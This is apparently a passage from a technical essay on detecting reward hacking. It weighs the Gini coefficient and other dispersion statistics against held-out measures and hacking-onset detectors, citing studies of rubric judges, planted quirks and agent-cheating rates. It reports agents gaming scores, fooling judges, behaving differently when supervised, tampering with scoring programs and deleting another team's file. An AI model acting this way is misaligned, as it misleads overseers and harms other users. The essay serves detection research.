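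Reinforcement learning has no close equivalent of the fixed wage, because an agent whose reward never varies has nothing to learn from. But the model also allows for cases where rewarding a measured task does no harm. For example, if teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, rewarding test results can improve both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that all attributes compete for resources.

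Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. An agent has a limited budget of effort for N dimensions of quality, but the evaluation covers only K of them. The designer gives dimension i a weight of wᵢ and the evaluation gives it a weight of rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation, instead of the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent acts as if its weights were

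w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for the dimensions that the evaluation covers

w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for the others

and the distortion index for each dimension is

Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ / wᵢ

Every dimension outside the evaluation has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest of any dimension. Wang and Huang prove that if each extra unit of effort adds less quality than the one before, the agent never puts more effort into these dimensions than the designer would want, and its overall result is worse than the best possible.

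Suppose a language model divides nine units of effort between correctness, brevity and honesty about its own uncertainty. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer gives all three a weight of 1, while the evaluation gives correctness and brevity a weight of 1 each and omits honesty. If λ is 0.5, the distortion indices are 1, 1 and 0.5. The agent divides its effort 4, 4 and 1, for qualities of 2, 2 and 1, while the designer would prefer three units on each, for a quality of 1.73. The two measured qualities are equal, so their Gini coefficient is 0.

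The distortion index can also be perfectly even when the scores are not, because it compares an agent's incentives with its designer's aims, while a dispersion statistic compares the agent's scores with each other. If a designer values correctness three times as much as brevity and the evaluation uses the same weights, both indices are 1. The optimal qualities are then in a ratio of three to one, which gives a Gini of 0.25, even though the agent is doing exactly what the designer wants.

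Because the dimensions share a budget, whether one gets too much or too little effort depends only on the relative sizes of the indices. Wang and Huang interpret an index above 1 as too much effort and one below 1 as too little, but this isn't generally true. In the three-way example, correctness has an index of exactly 1 and still gets four units instead of three. If the evaluation's weights on correctness and brevity were 0.8, both indices would be 0.9, yet each dimension would still get about 3.9 units.

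To calculate the indices, an engineer needs a list of the dimensions, the designer's weights, the evaluation's weights and λ. Wang and Huang suggest estimating the designer's weights from experts or user studies, and finding the evaluation's weights by testing how the reward responds to small changes in quality. They would estimate λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The list is the hardest to obtain because it must include the goals that nobody thought to score. Even with a complete list, all the dimensions omitted from the evaluation have the same index, so the engineer can't tell from the ranking which of them will suffer most.

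Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation becomes less complete as agents acquire more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so there are 55 dimensions to evaluate if each tool and each pair adds one. Checking each tool separately covers 18 per cent of these dimensions, and with 20 tools it covers less than 10 per cent. These figures depend on how one counts dimensions, and Wang and Huang leave experimental tests to future work.

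### Wrong weights, wrong proxy, wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three kinds. A reward with the wrong weights includes the right quantities but weights them incorrectly relative to their importance. A reward with the wrong proxy substitutes a different quantity for what the designer cares about. A reward with the wrong scope measures the right quantity, but only in some places or at some times.

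The warehouse robot can go wrong in all three ways. If speed has too much weight, the robot takes the shortcut and gets a low distance score. If the operator measures parcel care by counting complaints, the robot can hide dented parcels at the bottom of the pile and keep a high score. If the operator measures distance from people only in the packing area, the robot can brush past them in the corridor without lowering its score. A dispersion statistic can therefore detect wrong weights, but it usually misses the other two problems unless somebody also records the neglected quantity.

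Pan and colleagues designed nine faulty rewards for four simulations and trained neural networks of different sizes on them. The table shows how many of these rewards led to a fall in the true reward.

| Kind of fault | Rewards tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong proxy | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five harmful rewards were therefore of kinds that a dispersion statistic would probably miss. The researchers chose the nine rewards themselves, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often each kind occurs in practice. Also, one Atari reward is listed as harmless in the table, although it lowered the true reward when training went on for longer.

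In a traffic simulation, the true reward was for short journeys, but the training reward was for high average speed. Small networks let a car merge from a slip road, which slightly slowed traffic on the main road. Larger networks stopped the car before it merged. This raised average speed, because the main road had more cars and they could now move faster, but it also raised average journey time, because the stopped car never reached its destination. The stopped car barely accelerated, so a separate score for smooth driving might well have been high too.

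A simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic is an even clearer case of balanced gaming. The training reward covered public health and the economic cost of restrictions but ignored political cost. Pan and colleagues classify this reward as a wrong proxy. Agents with larger networks imposed strict rules early, before there were many signs of illness. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the agents did well on both measured objectives. But they risked public unrest over rules that seemed unnecessary.

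In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply once networks passed a certain size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors whose results they tabulate did poorly on at least one of five tasks, where it had a below 60 per cent chance of rating a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The experiments used small networks in simulations, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

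### One loophole for every objective

Measuring every goal does not help if one flaw affects all the measurements. Suppose the warehouse robot's four scores come from a single log, and the log skips any minute when the robot loses its wireless connection. A robot that learned to drive recklessly only in dead spots could score close to 1 on all four.

The bucket in Tomato Watering works in the same way. If each plant were a separate objective, using the bucket would raise all their scores to the maximum together. Adding the hidden score to the vector would help detect this only if the scores were suitably scaled. GPT-5-mini's raw scores of 13.3 (visible) and 3.4 (hidden) have a Gini of 0.30. Dividing them by their approximate maximums of 55 and 15 gives 0.24 and 0.23, which lowers the Gini to 0.01. But only an agent that uses the bucket can get close to 55, so this scale uses a cheating agent's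 score as the standard of good performance.

Language-model training has a similar weak point when developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a joint bias and random noise. If the bias raises every criterion's score by the same amount, the gap between the best and worst scores stays the same, but the Gini coefficient falls because the mean rises.

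With pass-or-fail criteria, even the gap shrinks. Suppose responses truly satisfy a criterion with probability p, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction f of the failures. The measured pass rate is then

p + f(1 − p)

so differences between criteria shrink by a factor of 1 − f. If the true pass rates are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the judge passes half of all failures, the measured rates are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6. The gap falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the Gini from 0.27 to 0.09. An agent that learned to write responses that fool the judge more often would look better and more balanced at the same time.

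Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found growing errors of this kind when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each check, a panel of three stronger models reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous one. The share that all three rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. The judge often accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for points that a response only implied, or passed a response for being on the right topic. Such leniency could affect almost any criterion.

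The strength of the halo effect, in which one impression of a response influences a judge's verdict on every criterion, is less clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges consider one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid this effect, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' judges grade a whole rubric at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the measured halo effect depends heavily on the calibration. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

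The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments were incomplete, so a better judge did not solve the problem. About 90 per cent of the weight was on including things such as facts and disclaimers, and only about 9 per cent was on avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The gap between the two narrowed from 24.0 to 7.1 percentage points, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.15 to 0.04.

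By either statistic, the model looked more balanced after training. But the panel, comparing medical responses without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent of prompts. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Such ratings and the second, stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) are both held-out measures. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, so these figures don't show how much the result would vary between runs.

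The gap narrowed because the heavily rewarded criteria started with lower scores and the agent favoured them, so no shared loophole was needed. Gaming can even out an agent's scores whenever the objective that is easiest to exploit also starts with the lowest score.

### Taking turns

Even when every goal has an accurate score, averaging can hide an imbalance, as it did for the robot that alternated between the shortcut and the outer wall. In the extreme case, an agent's scores alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its average scores have a Gini of 0, although each reading has a Gini of 0.5.

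Multi-objective researchers call this the difference between scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. The first method averages the reward vectors over many episodes and then applies a utility function to the average. The second applies the function to each episode and then averages the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy averages 50 per cent more than another on both objectives but has a utility of zero in every episode. This would happen if, for instance, utility were the product of the two rewards, and the policy gave 3 on one objective and 0 on the other in half the episodes and the reverse in the rest. A policy that reliably gave 1 on each would then be better.

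According to Hayes and colleagues, averaging first is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that the utility functions researchers typically use with this method encourage balance only in the average. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third option, applying the function to each individual reward and summing the results. All three methods give the same ranking when utility is linear, but their rankings can differ when it isn't.

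An engineer faces the same choice with a dispersion statistic. The table gives the gap between two objectives' average scores for three agents with the same overall average.

| Behaviour | Gap within one step | Gap within one episode | Gap over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates from one episode to the next | 1 | 1 | 0 |

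A longer window can hide an imbalance but can't create one, because the gap between averages is never larger than the average of the gaps, and the same is true of the variance. Very short windows cause false alarms, since a robot has a speed of zero while it stops to recharge.

The best window is the longest period over which the designer would let a surplus at one time offset a shortage at another. The warehouse operator might accept averaging battery use over a week, but keeping well clear of people on Tuesday does not make up for hitting someone on Monday. The survey gives the medical example of a patient who has only one course of treatment for an illness. If that treatment fails, good average results across all patients do little to compensate that patient.

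For a language model, the natural unit is often a single response, but when each response scores 0 or 1, average scores don't show how often it meets both objectives at once. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct and half are short. A quarter will be both if the two properties are independent, but none will be if the model alternates between long correct answers and short wrong ones. The average scores are (0.5, 0.5) in either case, so the engineer should also count the responses that succeed on both objectives. For the model that Li and colleagues trained with brevity gated on correctness, independence would make 15.5 per cent of responses both correct and short. The actual figure was 16 per cent, which gives no sign that the model alternates between the objectives.

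An agent may also change its behaviour with circumstances rather than over time. Suppose a robot scores 0.6 for speed and 0.9 for distance from people when a supervisor is present, and the reverse when nobody is watching. If the supervisor is there half the time, both scores will average close to 0.75 every week. Separate averages for supervised and unsupervised periods would each show a gap of 0.3, in opposite directions. The engineer therefore has to group the scores by whatever the agent might be responding to, such as the user, the type of task or the presence of a supervisor.

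## Adding a reference point, and measuring the detector's errors

A dispersion statistic compares an agent's scores with one another, so it can't show that one of them has fallen, but comparing them with another model's scores can. In Li and colleagues' mathematics models, the Gini coefficient barely separated the Qwen3-1.7B that learned to give negative answers from the honest one. Comparing each with the untrained model separates them easily, because honest training raised both scores, while the gaming model's correctness fell.

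However, the choice of reference matters. The model that learned to make short guesses beat the untrained model on both objectives, and looked bad only when compared with the model trained on correctness alone.

### Counting the samples that beat a baseline

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, make this kind of comparison one sample at a time. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, which generates images from text prompts, using four reward models, which are programs that score images. CLIP and ICT measure how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP estimate how much people would like it. Ba and colleagues argue that when training games one reward, that score keeps rising while the image's scores from the other reward models fall, and that averages over many images can hide the imbalance.

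For each sample i, let Rᵢ be the reward vector of the trained model's image and Bᵢ that of the original model's image. The two measures they propose are

Joint Domination Rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Rᵢ dominates Bᵢ]

Joint Collapse Rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Bᵢ dominates Rᵢ]

where N is the number of samples, 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and "dominates" means Pareto dominance.

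In one run, they trained the model on CLIP alone and tracked all four scores. The results show why the direction of each change is useful.

| Reward model | Original score | Change after 200 steps | After 300 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.29 | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.77 | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.26 | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.78 | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

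The four final changes are split between gains and losses, which is obvious from their signs but not from their average, a healthy-looking gain of 1.6 per cent. The Gini coefficient of the raw scores barely reflects the split either, moving only from 0.243 to 0.250, because most of the unevenness in those scores comes from the reward models' different scales.

These results don't prove gaming, though. Ba and colleagues present this run as evidence that the rewards conflict, and near the Pareto front, even a model that isn't gaming has to give up some of one reward to gain more of another. But they also report that images from CLIP training eventually become blurred and pixelated, which supports the gaming interpretation.

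The joint rates come from a separate comparison on a standard set of prompts, using the best checkpoint (saved version) from each baseline run. The table shows the percentage of images that improved on each reward and on all four together. The last column gives the remainder, almost all of which are images that improved on some rewards and got worse on others.

| Training reward | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP | All four better | All four worse | Remainder |
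|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 52.6 | 49.0 | 46.8 | 47.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 82.8 |
| HPS only | 37.1 | 50.1 | 88.3 | 41.7 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 88.9 |
| HP only | 44.3 | 52.5 | 57.3 | 90.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 82.2 |
| Weighted sum of all four | 46.5 | 50.8 | 86.0 | 56.4 | 13.4 | 2.6 | 84.0 |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 43.6 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 80.5 |

Counting how many images improved guards against misleading averages. After CLIP-only training, the average HPS score was higher than the original model's (0.2915 against 0.2856), but only 46.8 per cent of images had improved on HPS. Large gains in a minority of images must have raised the average.

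The collapse rate is less useful for detecting gaming than its name suggests. An image that games one reward has improved on that reward, so it can't be worse on all four. Training on HPS alone raised the HPS score of 88.3 per cent of images, yet the collapse rate was only 3.1 per cent. Images that game one reward are counted in the last column, but so are more than 80 per cent of all images under every method, including the best one.

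By chance alone, most images would improve on some rewards and get worse on others. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, one image in 16 (6.25 per cent) would improve on all four rewards and one in 16 would get worse on all four. The CLIP-only figures of 8.1 and 9.1 per cent are not far from that. With two rewards, the chance level is 25 per cent, so engineers can't compare joint rates that cover different numbers of rewards.

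Ba and colleagues' own method starts by generating 50 images for each prompt and finding those on the Pareto front. Training then moves weaker images towards the front using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another that requires the least total movement. The method improved 47.98 per cent of images on both ICT and HP, the two rewards that best predict human preferences. Ba and colleagues report a gain of 11 percentage points over the next-best method, HP-only training, which they say improved 36.15 per cent on both. But they also report that HP-only training improved 52.45 per cent of images on ICT and 90.26 per cent on HP. If those individual rates are right, at least 42.71 per cent must have improved on both, so the gain is at most about 5 points.

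Their formal definition of hacking uses another reference point, the highest score an acceptable image for the same prompt can reach. An image is hacked if it exceeds that ceiling on at least one reward and people would rate it below the worst acceptable image. Ceilings vary between prompts, so a score that is ordinary for one prompt may be suspicious for another. But an engineer can only estimate a ceiling from a sample of images, and a genuinely better image would also exceed the estimate.

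### When the rewards share a flaw

An image that exploits a weakness common to all four reward models counts as an improvement in the Joint Domination Rate. This could easily happen. In the CLIP-only run, a team that measured only CLIP and ICT would have seen both scores rise by more than 6 per cent and had no reason to worry, because the decline appeared only in HPS and HP, which measure something else.

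HPS and HP may also share a weakness. Ba and colleagues report that training on HPS eventually produces over-saturated colours, unnatural sharpness and vertical stripes, while training on HP produces odd edges and over-saturated transitions between colours. Over-saturating an image might therefore raise both scores.

As a check on the rewards, ten annotators compared images from the new method with images from the alternatives, on 300 prompts from a different collection. They preferred the new method to the original model 76.3 per cent of the time, and to the model trained on the weighted sum of all four rewards 79.6 per cent of the time. By the joint rates, weighted training clearly improved on the original model, since 13.4 per cent of images got better on every reward and only 2.6 per cent got worse on every reward. Yet the weighted model did no better than the original when compared with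 the new method. The difference between 76.3 and 79.6 per cent could be chance, but the annotators' choices show no sign of the improvement that the four rewards measured.

### Held-out measures beside each reward

A held-out measure can expose a shared flaw because the agent is never trained to improve that measure. The simplest use is to plot it beside each reward component during training. Suppose the warehouse robot's parcel-care score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over a month, while the share of customers who report damage rises from 2 to 6 per cent. The parcel-care score has stopped measuring care, even if all four of the robot's scores are now equal. If several components rise as the held-out measure worsens, the engineer may need to train on each reward alone to find which one causes the decline.

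*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment that can be used to check how well held-out measures work. In CHERRL, one language model scores each response on its merits, and a second adds a bonus if the response has a planted quirk, such as praising itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and then gave it three tests not used in training.

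| Training | IFBench (following instructions) | Arena-Hard (general questions) | WritingBench (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bonus for a certain format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |

IFBench and WritingBench expose all three gamed models, but the model that learned to praise itself gets the highest score on Arena-Hard. That benchmark uses another language model as a judge to compare pairs of answers, and the researchers suspect that some of the exploits happen to suit the judge's preferences. A held-out measure therefore has to be free of the flaw the agent exploited, as well as absent from training.

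The choice of reference model matters for these tests as well. In CHERRL's medical tasks, the untrained model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench test. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, while models that exploited a bonus for certain words or for a tone of blessing scored 44.4 and 43.2. Both gamed models look slightly improved compared with the untrained one, but they learned less than the model trained without a bonus, which scored 3.0 and 4.2 points higher.

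A held-out measure can also be too coarse. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes small language models that play the word game Wordle. One was trained to imitate a script that collected points for partly correct guesses. The share of games it solved rose from 53.0 to 64.5 per cent, so someone who tracked only solved games would have chosen the gamed model. But a finer measure, which gives more credit for solving a game in fewer turns, fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

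Software can monitor a held-out measure. *EvalStop*, a method for computing clusters that train many language models at once, stops a job after its evaluation score falls a set number of times in a row. In a simulation that mixed hacked and healthy jobs, it caught 99 per cent of the hacked jobs and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones, and 98 per cent of the jobs it flagged were hacked. However, the programmers of a simulator decide how a hacked job's scores behave. Real runs may be less clear, since two evaluations of the same search agent in Verma's work differed by more than the decline that mattered.

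### Which objective drives the decisions

A high score doesn't show that an agent worked for it. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a measure of how much each reward component affects what an agent does. They define the influence of component i in a situation s as

influence of i = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

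where π*(s) is the best action under the full reward, π*₋ᵢ(s) is the best action if component i is removed, and ‖…‖ is the distance between the two actions.

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses a speed of a metres per second, and three components value that choice as follows:

- speed: 5 − (a − 2)²
- distance from people: 5 − 3(a − 1)²
- battery use: 10, whatever the speed

The total is highest at 1.25 metres per second. Without the distance component, the best speed would be 2, so distance has an influence of 0.75. Without the speed component, the best speed would be 1, so speed has an influence of 0.25. Battery use has an influence of 0. At the chosen speed, the three components are worth about 4.4, 4.8 and 10, so a dispersion statistic would identify battery use as the dominant objective although it doesn't affect the chosen speed.

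Finding a new best policy without each component would take far too long, so MacGlashan and colleagues use an approximation. Their agent learns a separate value estimate for each component, and the weighted sum of these is the estimate for the whole reward. At each step, they compare the direction in which the full estimate would adjust the action with the direction in which it would do so if one component were left out. The size of the difference is that component's influence.

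They applied this to a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and loses it for falling. During one walk, forward progress had more influence than avoiding a fall except when the robot was close to falling into a pit and when it met an obstacle it couldn't pass. After meeting the obstacle, it preferred standing still to risking a fall. In a simulated moon landing, avoiding a crash had a strong influence early in training and a weaker one later, while the reward for landing had almost no influence at first.

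For a robot with badly weighted rewards, a chart of influence could show that speed determines its route even when people are close by, which would be a more direct sign of trouble than uneven scores. But low influence can be harmless, since distance from people should not affect the robot's decisions in an empty aisle. Influence also describes the reward the agent received, so a goal the designer left out has no influence to measure. A component with a flawed score may still have exactly the influence its designer intended.

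The method also assumes that the total reward is a weighted sum, and it depends on accurate value estimates for every component. GRPO, the training algorithm used in most of the language-model experiments described earlier, doesn't learn value estimates. MacGlashan and colleagues define the method for actions that vary continuously, such as speed, and suggest comparing probabilities when an agent chooses between separate options. They use influence to find out why training goes wrong, and they don't test it as a detector of gaming.

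### Runs with known answers

To measure a detector's errors, researchers need runs that they have labelled as gamed or honest without using the detector. CHERRL makes this easier because its researchers know which flaw they planted. Its training reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the response has the quirk and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers can follow the clean score and the bonus separately, which is impossible with an ordinary judge whose biases nobody knows.

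They tried four quirks on each of two sets of tasks, and hacking emerged in six of the eight runs. They defined its onset as the first step at which two quantities both exceeded their thresholds: the average difference between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses that had the quirk. They fixed 12 pairs of thresholds in advance, took the most common resulting step as the onset, and reported the earliest and latest steps as a range. This definition doesn't require the clean score to fall, so it marks when exploitation began, which may not be when it became harmful.

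They then gave several detectors the training logs, with the clean score and the bonus hidden. The most accurate detector, an AI agent called RHDA-Plus, compares early and late responses, guesses what the exploit is, tests the guess and narrows down when the exploit began. A simpler monitor judged each training step in isolation.

| Tasks and planted quirk | Onset (range) | RHDA-Plus | Step-by-step monitor |
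|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Medical, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |

RHDA-Plus was inside the range four times and within six steps of it the other two times. The monitor missed all three medical cases, and also giving it the visible reward didn't help. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself evidently helped more than checking the current score again.

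But hacking occurred in all six of these runs, so the comparison can't measure false alarms. A detector that reported hacking in every run would also have missed none. The two runs without hacking could serve as initial controls, although two are far too few to estimate an error rate.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran a larger study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, and had three experts label 2,156 of them. The first version of the study reported a precision of 78.4 per cent (the share of flagged episodes that involved hacking) and a recall of 81.7 per cent (the share of hacking episodes that the detectors flagged).

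These figures are hard to apply to a dispersion statistic for several reasons. Two of the six detectors compare the training reward with the true reward, which an engineer usually doesn't have. A third looks for anomalies in the reward's mean, variance and other statistics, which describe how one reward varies over time, not how several objectives differ. Shihab and colleagues also chose the thresholds by cross-validation on the same 2,156 episodes they used for the reported scores, so the detectors would probably do worse in unfamiliar environments. For the other 13,091 episodes, they counted hacking whenever at least three detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and exclude those episodes when calculating precision and recall.

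Honest controls also need to have changed about as much as the gamed models, because a detector may be responding to change itself. The Wordle experiments tested this by comparing gamed models with a harmless one that had moved equally far from the original, using a statistical measure of how differently two models choose their guesses. None of six diagnostics met the criterion, set in advance, for being specific to hacking. One reacted to every gamed model but also to the best honest one. The experiments used a very small model and one random seed, so they don't establish whether the same is true of larger systems. Labels also need checking, since one model passed the test for hacking and then failed it on a repeat.

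A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Ba and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for signs of hacking in generated images, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 samples. If 90 per cent of those samples had been normal, a program that called every image normal would have done almost as well. The Frontier AI Trends Report from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, covers false positives and missed cases separately. The institute's researchers revised their cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used cheating cases found by hand to estimate how many it missed. They treat the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds.

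### The missing test for dispersion statistics

None of these studies tests the Gini coefficient, the variance or the gap across one agent's objectives as a detector of gaming. Ba and colleagues come closest in an appendix, where they examine each reward separately, measuring its mean, its spread and how far its distribution has shifted. They conclude that none of these measures can both detect hacking and identify the reward responsible.

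Their published averages allow a rough check of the Gini coefficient across the four rewards. The averages come from 50 images of one prompt at each of five points in training. Human experts judged that hacking began at step 200 and that HPS caused it.

| Training step | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.288 | 0.784 | 0.256 | 0.779 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.267 | 0.833 | 0.253 | 0.780 | 0.26 |
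| 300 | 0.220 | 0.873 | 0.245 | 0.780 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.192 | 0.858 | 0.230 | 0.780 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.159 | 0.866 | 0.224 | 0.780 | 0.33 |

The Gini rises at every check, which is encouraging, but it doesn't jump at step 200. It also doesn't identify HPS as the cause. CLIP falls most steeply and ICT has the highest score, while the HPS score itself declines. The rewards aren't on a common scale, and without an honest run on the same prompt, we can't tell how much the Gini would have risen anyway.

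Li and colleagues' published scores for the mathematics models they trained include honest runs. Counting each combination of model and objectives once, there are six gamed vectors and five honest ones. A gap above 0.80 would flag five of the six gamed vectors, while a Gini above 0.435 would flag only three. Neither threshold would flag an honest vector, so on this evidence the gap is the better detector.

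The evidence is very thin, however. Both thresholds are easy to choose once the answers are known. Three of the five honest vectors come from the same model, scored on different objectives. Even if all five were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 45 per cent would have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of them. The gap's error-free record still depends on the honest models being fairly weak.

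A proper test would fix the formula, scale and threshold before applying them to many new honest and gaming runs. The honest runs should include strong models, malfunctioning models, and models with good reasons to favour one objective. The test should measure both error rates, allowing for sampling noise, and show whether the statistic catches anything that a simple check for a falling objective would miss.

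### How common gaming is

How far to trust an alarm depends on how often agents cheat, as well as on the detector's error rates. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

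The rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan reports 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), lists 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

Take the hypothetical detector from the original argument, which catches 80 per cent of cheating runs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. If p is the share of runs that involve cheating, the share of alarms that are correct is

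0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Model | Cheating rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6 | 99 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 33 | 96 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 64 | 92 | 41% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 407 | 49 | 89% |

The detector's alarms are nearly always right for one model and nearly always wrong for another. An engineer who checked every alarm for GPT-6.2 Astra would examine about 16 honest runs for each one with cheating. That may be acceptable if a check takes a minute and cheating could do serious damage, but an alarm would be a poor reason to discard a run automatically.

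The table assumes the same error rates for every model, but they may differ. A strong model might have more uneven scores than a weak one when both are honest, as the mathematics models did. Cheating may also be more or less common in Gray Swan's scenarios than in an engineer's own tasks.

Published precision figures also depend on the base rate. *EvalStop*'s results imply that roughly two fifths of the jobs in its simulation were hacked. If only 0.8 per cent were hacked and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 98 to about 35 per cent. Shihab and colleagues report a precision of 78.4 per cent for their detectors, which would imply a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent if a fifth of the labelled episodes involved hacking, but 23 per cent if half of them did. Some of their environments were designed to provoke hacking, so ordinary training runs would probably contain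 less of it.

If the cheating rate is 0.8 per cent, a detector that catches 80 per cent of cheating needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.65 per cent for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is this low would take about 460 honest runs without a single false alarm. That may be feasible for short tasks, but hardly anyone can afford that many full training runs of a large model.

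Adding a second signal is an easier way to improve precision. If a held-out test had the same error rates as the first detector, and the two made their mistakes independently, 34 per cent of the runs that both flagged would involve cheating, compared with 6 per cent of the runs flagged by either one used alone. But the pair would catch only 64 per cent of cheating. Adding the variance to the Gini coefficient would help much less, because both use the same scores and will tend to make the same mistakes.

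An engineer who doesn't know the cheating rate can estimate it from the number of alarms. If a share q of all runs raises an alarm, then

p = (q − 0.1) / 0.7

If 12 per cent of runs raise an alarm, the estimated cheating rate is 2.9 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate were actually 12 per cent instead of 10, the same number of alarms could occur without any cheating. The engineer therefore also needs to inspect a random sample of runs, including some that raised no alarm.

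## What happens when balance itself is rewarded

Policy A for the warehouse robot scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 each for parcel care, battery use and distance from people. If the operator starts to penalise imbalance, the robot's easiest response is to slow down. When its speed score falls to 0.3, the variance, gap and Gini coefficient of its scores are all 0, but the robot is slower and no better on the other three objectives. Premise 5, that the statistic stays informative once people act on it, fails here because the statistic improves while the robot's performance gets worse.

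Slowing down raises the reward only if the penalty is large enough. If the reward is the average score minus λ times the gap, policy A gets 0.45 − 0.6λ and the slow robot gets 0.30, so the slow robot scores higher once λ exceeds 0.25. With K objectives the threshold is 1/K, because lowering the single highest score by a small amount reduces the average by 1/K of that amount and the penalty by λ times that amount. The Mazziotta-Pareto index, whose penalty has a fixed weight, gives both robots exactly 0.30.

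### Levelling down

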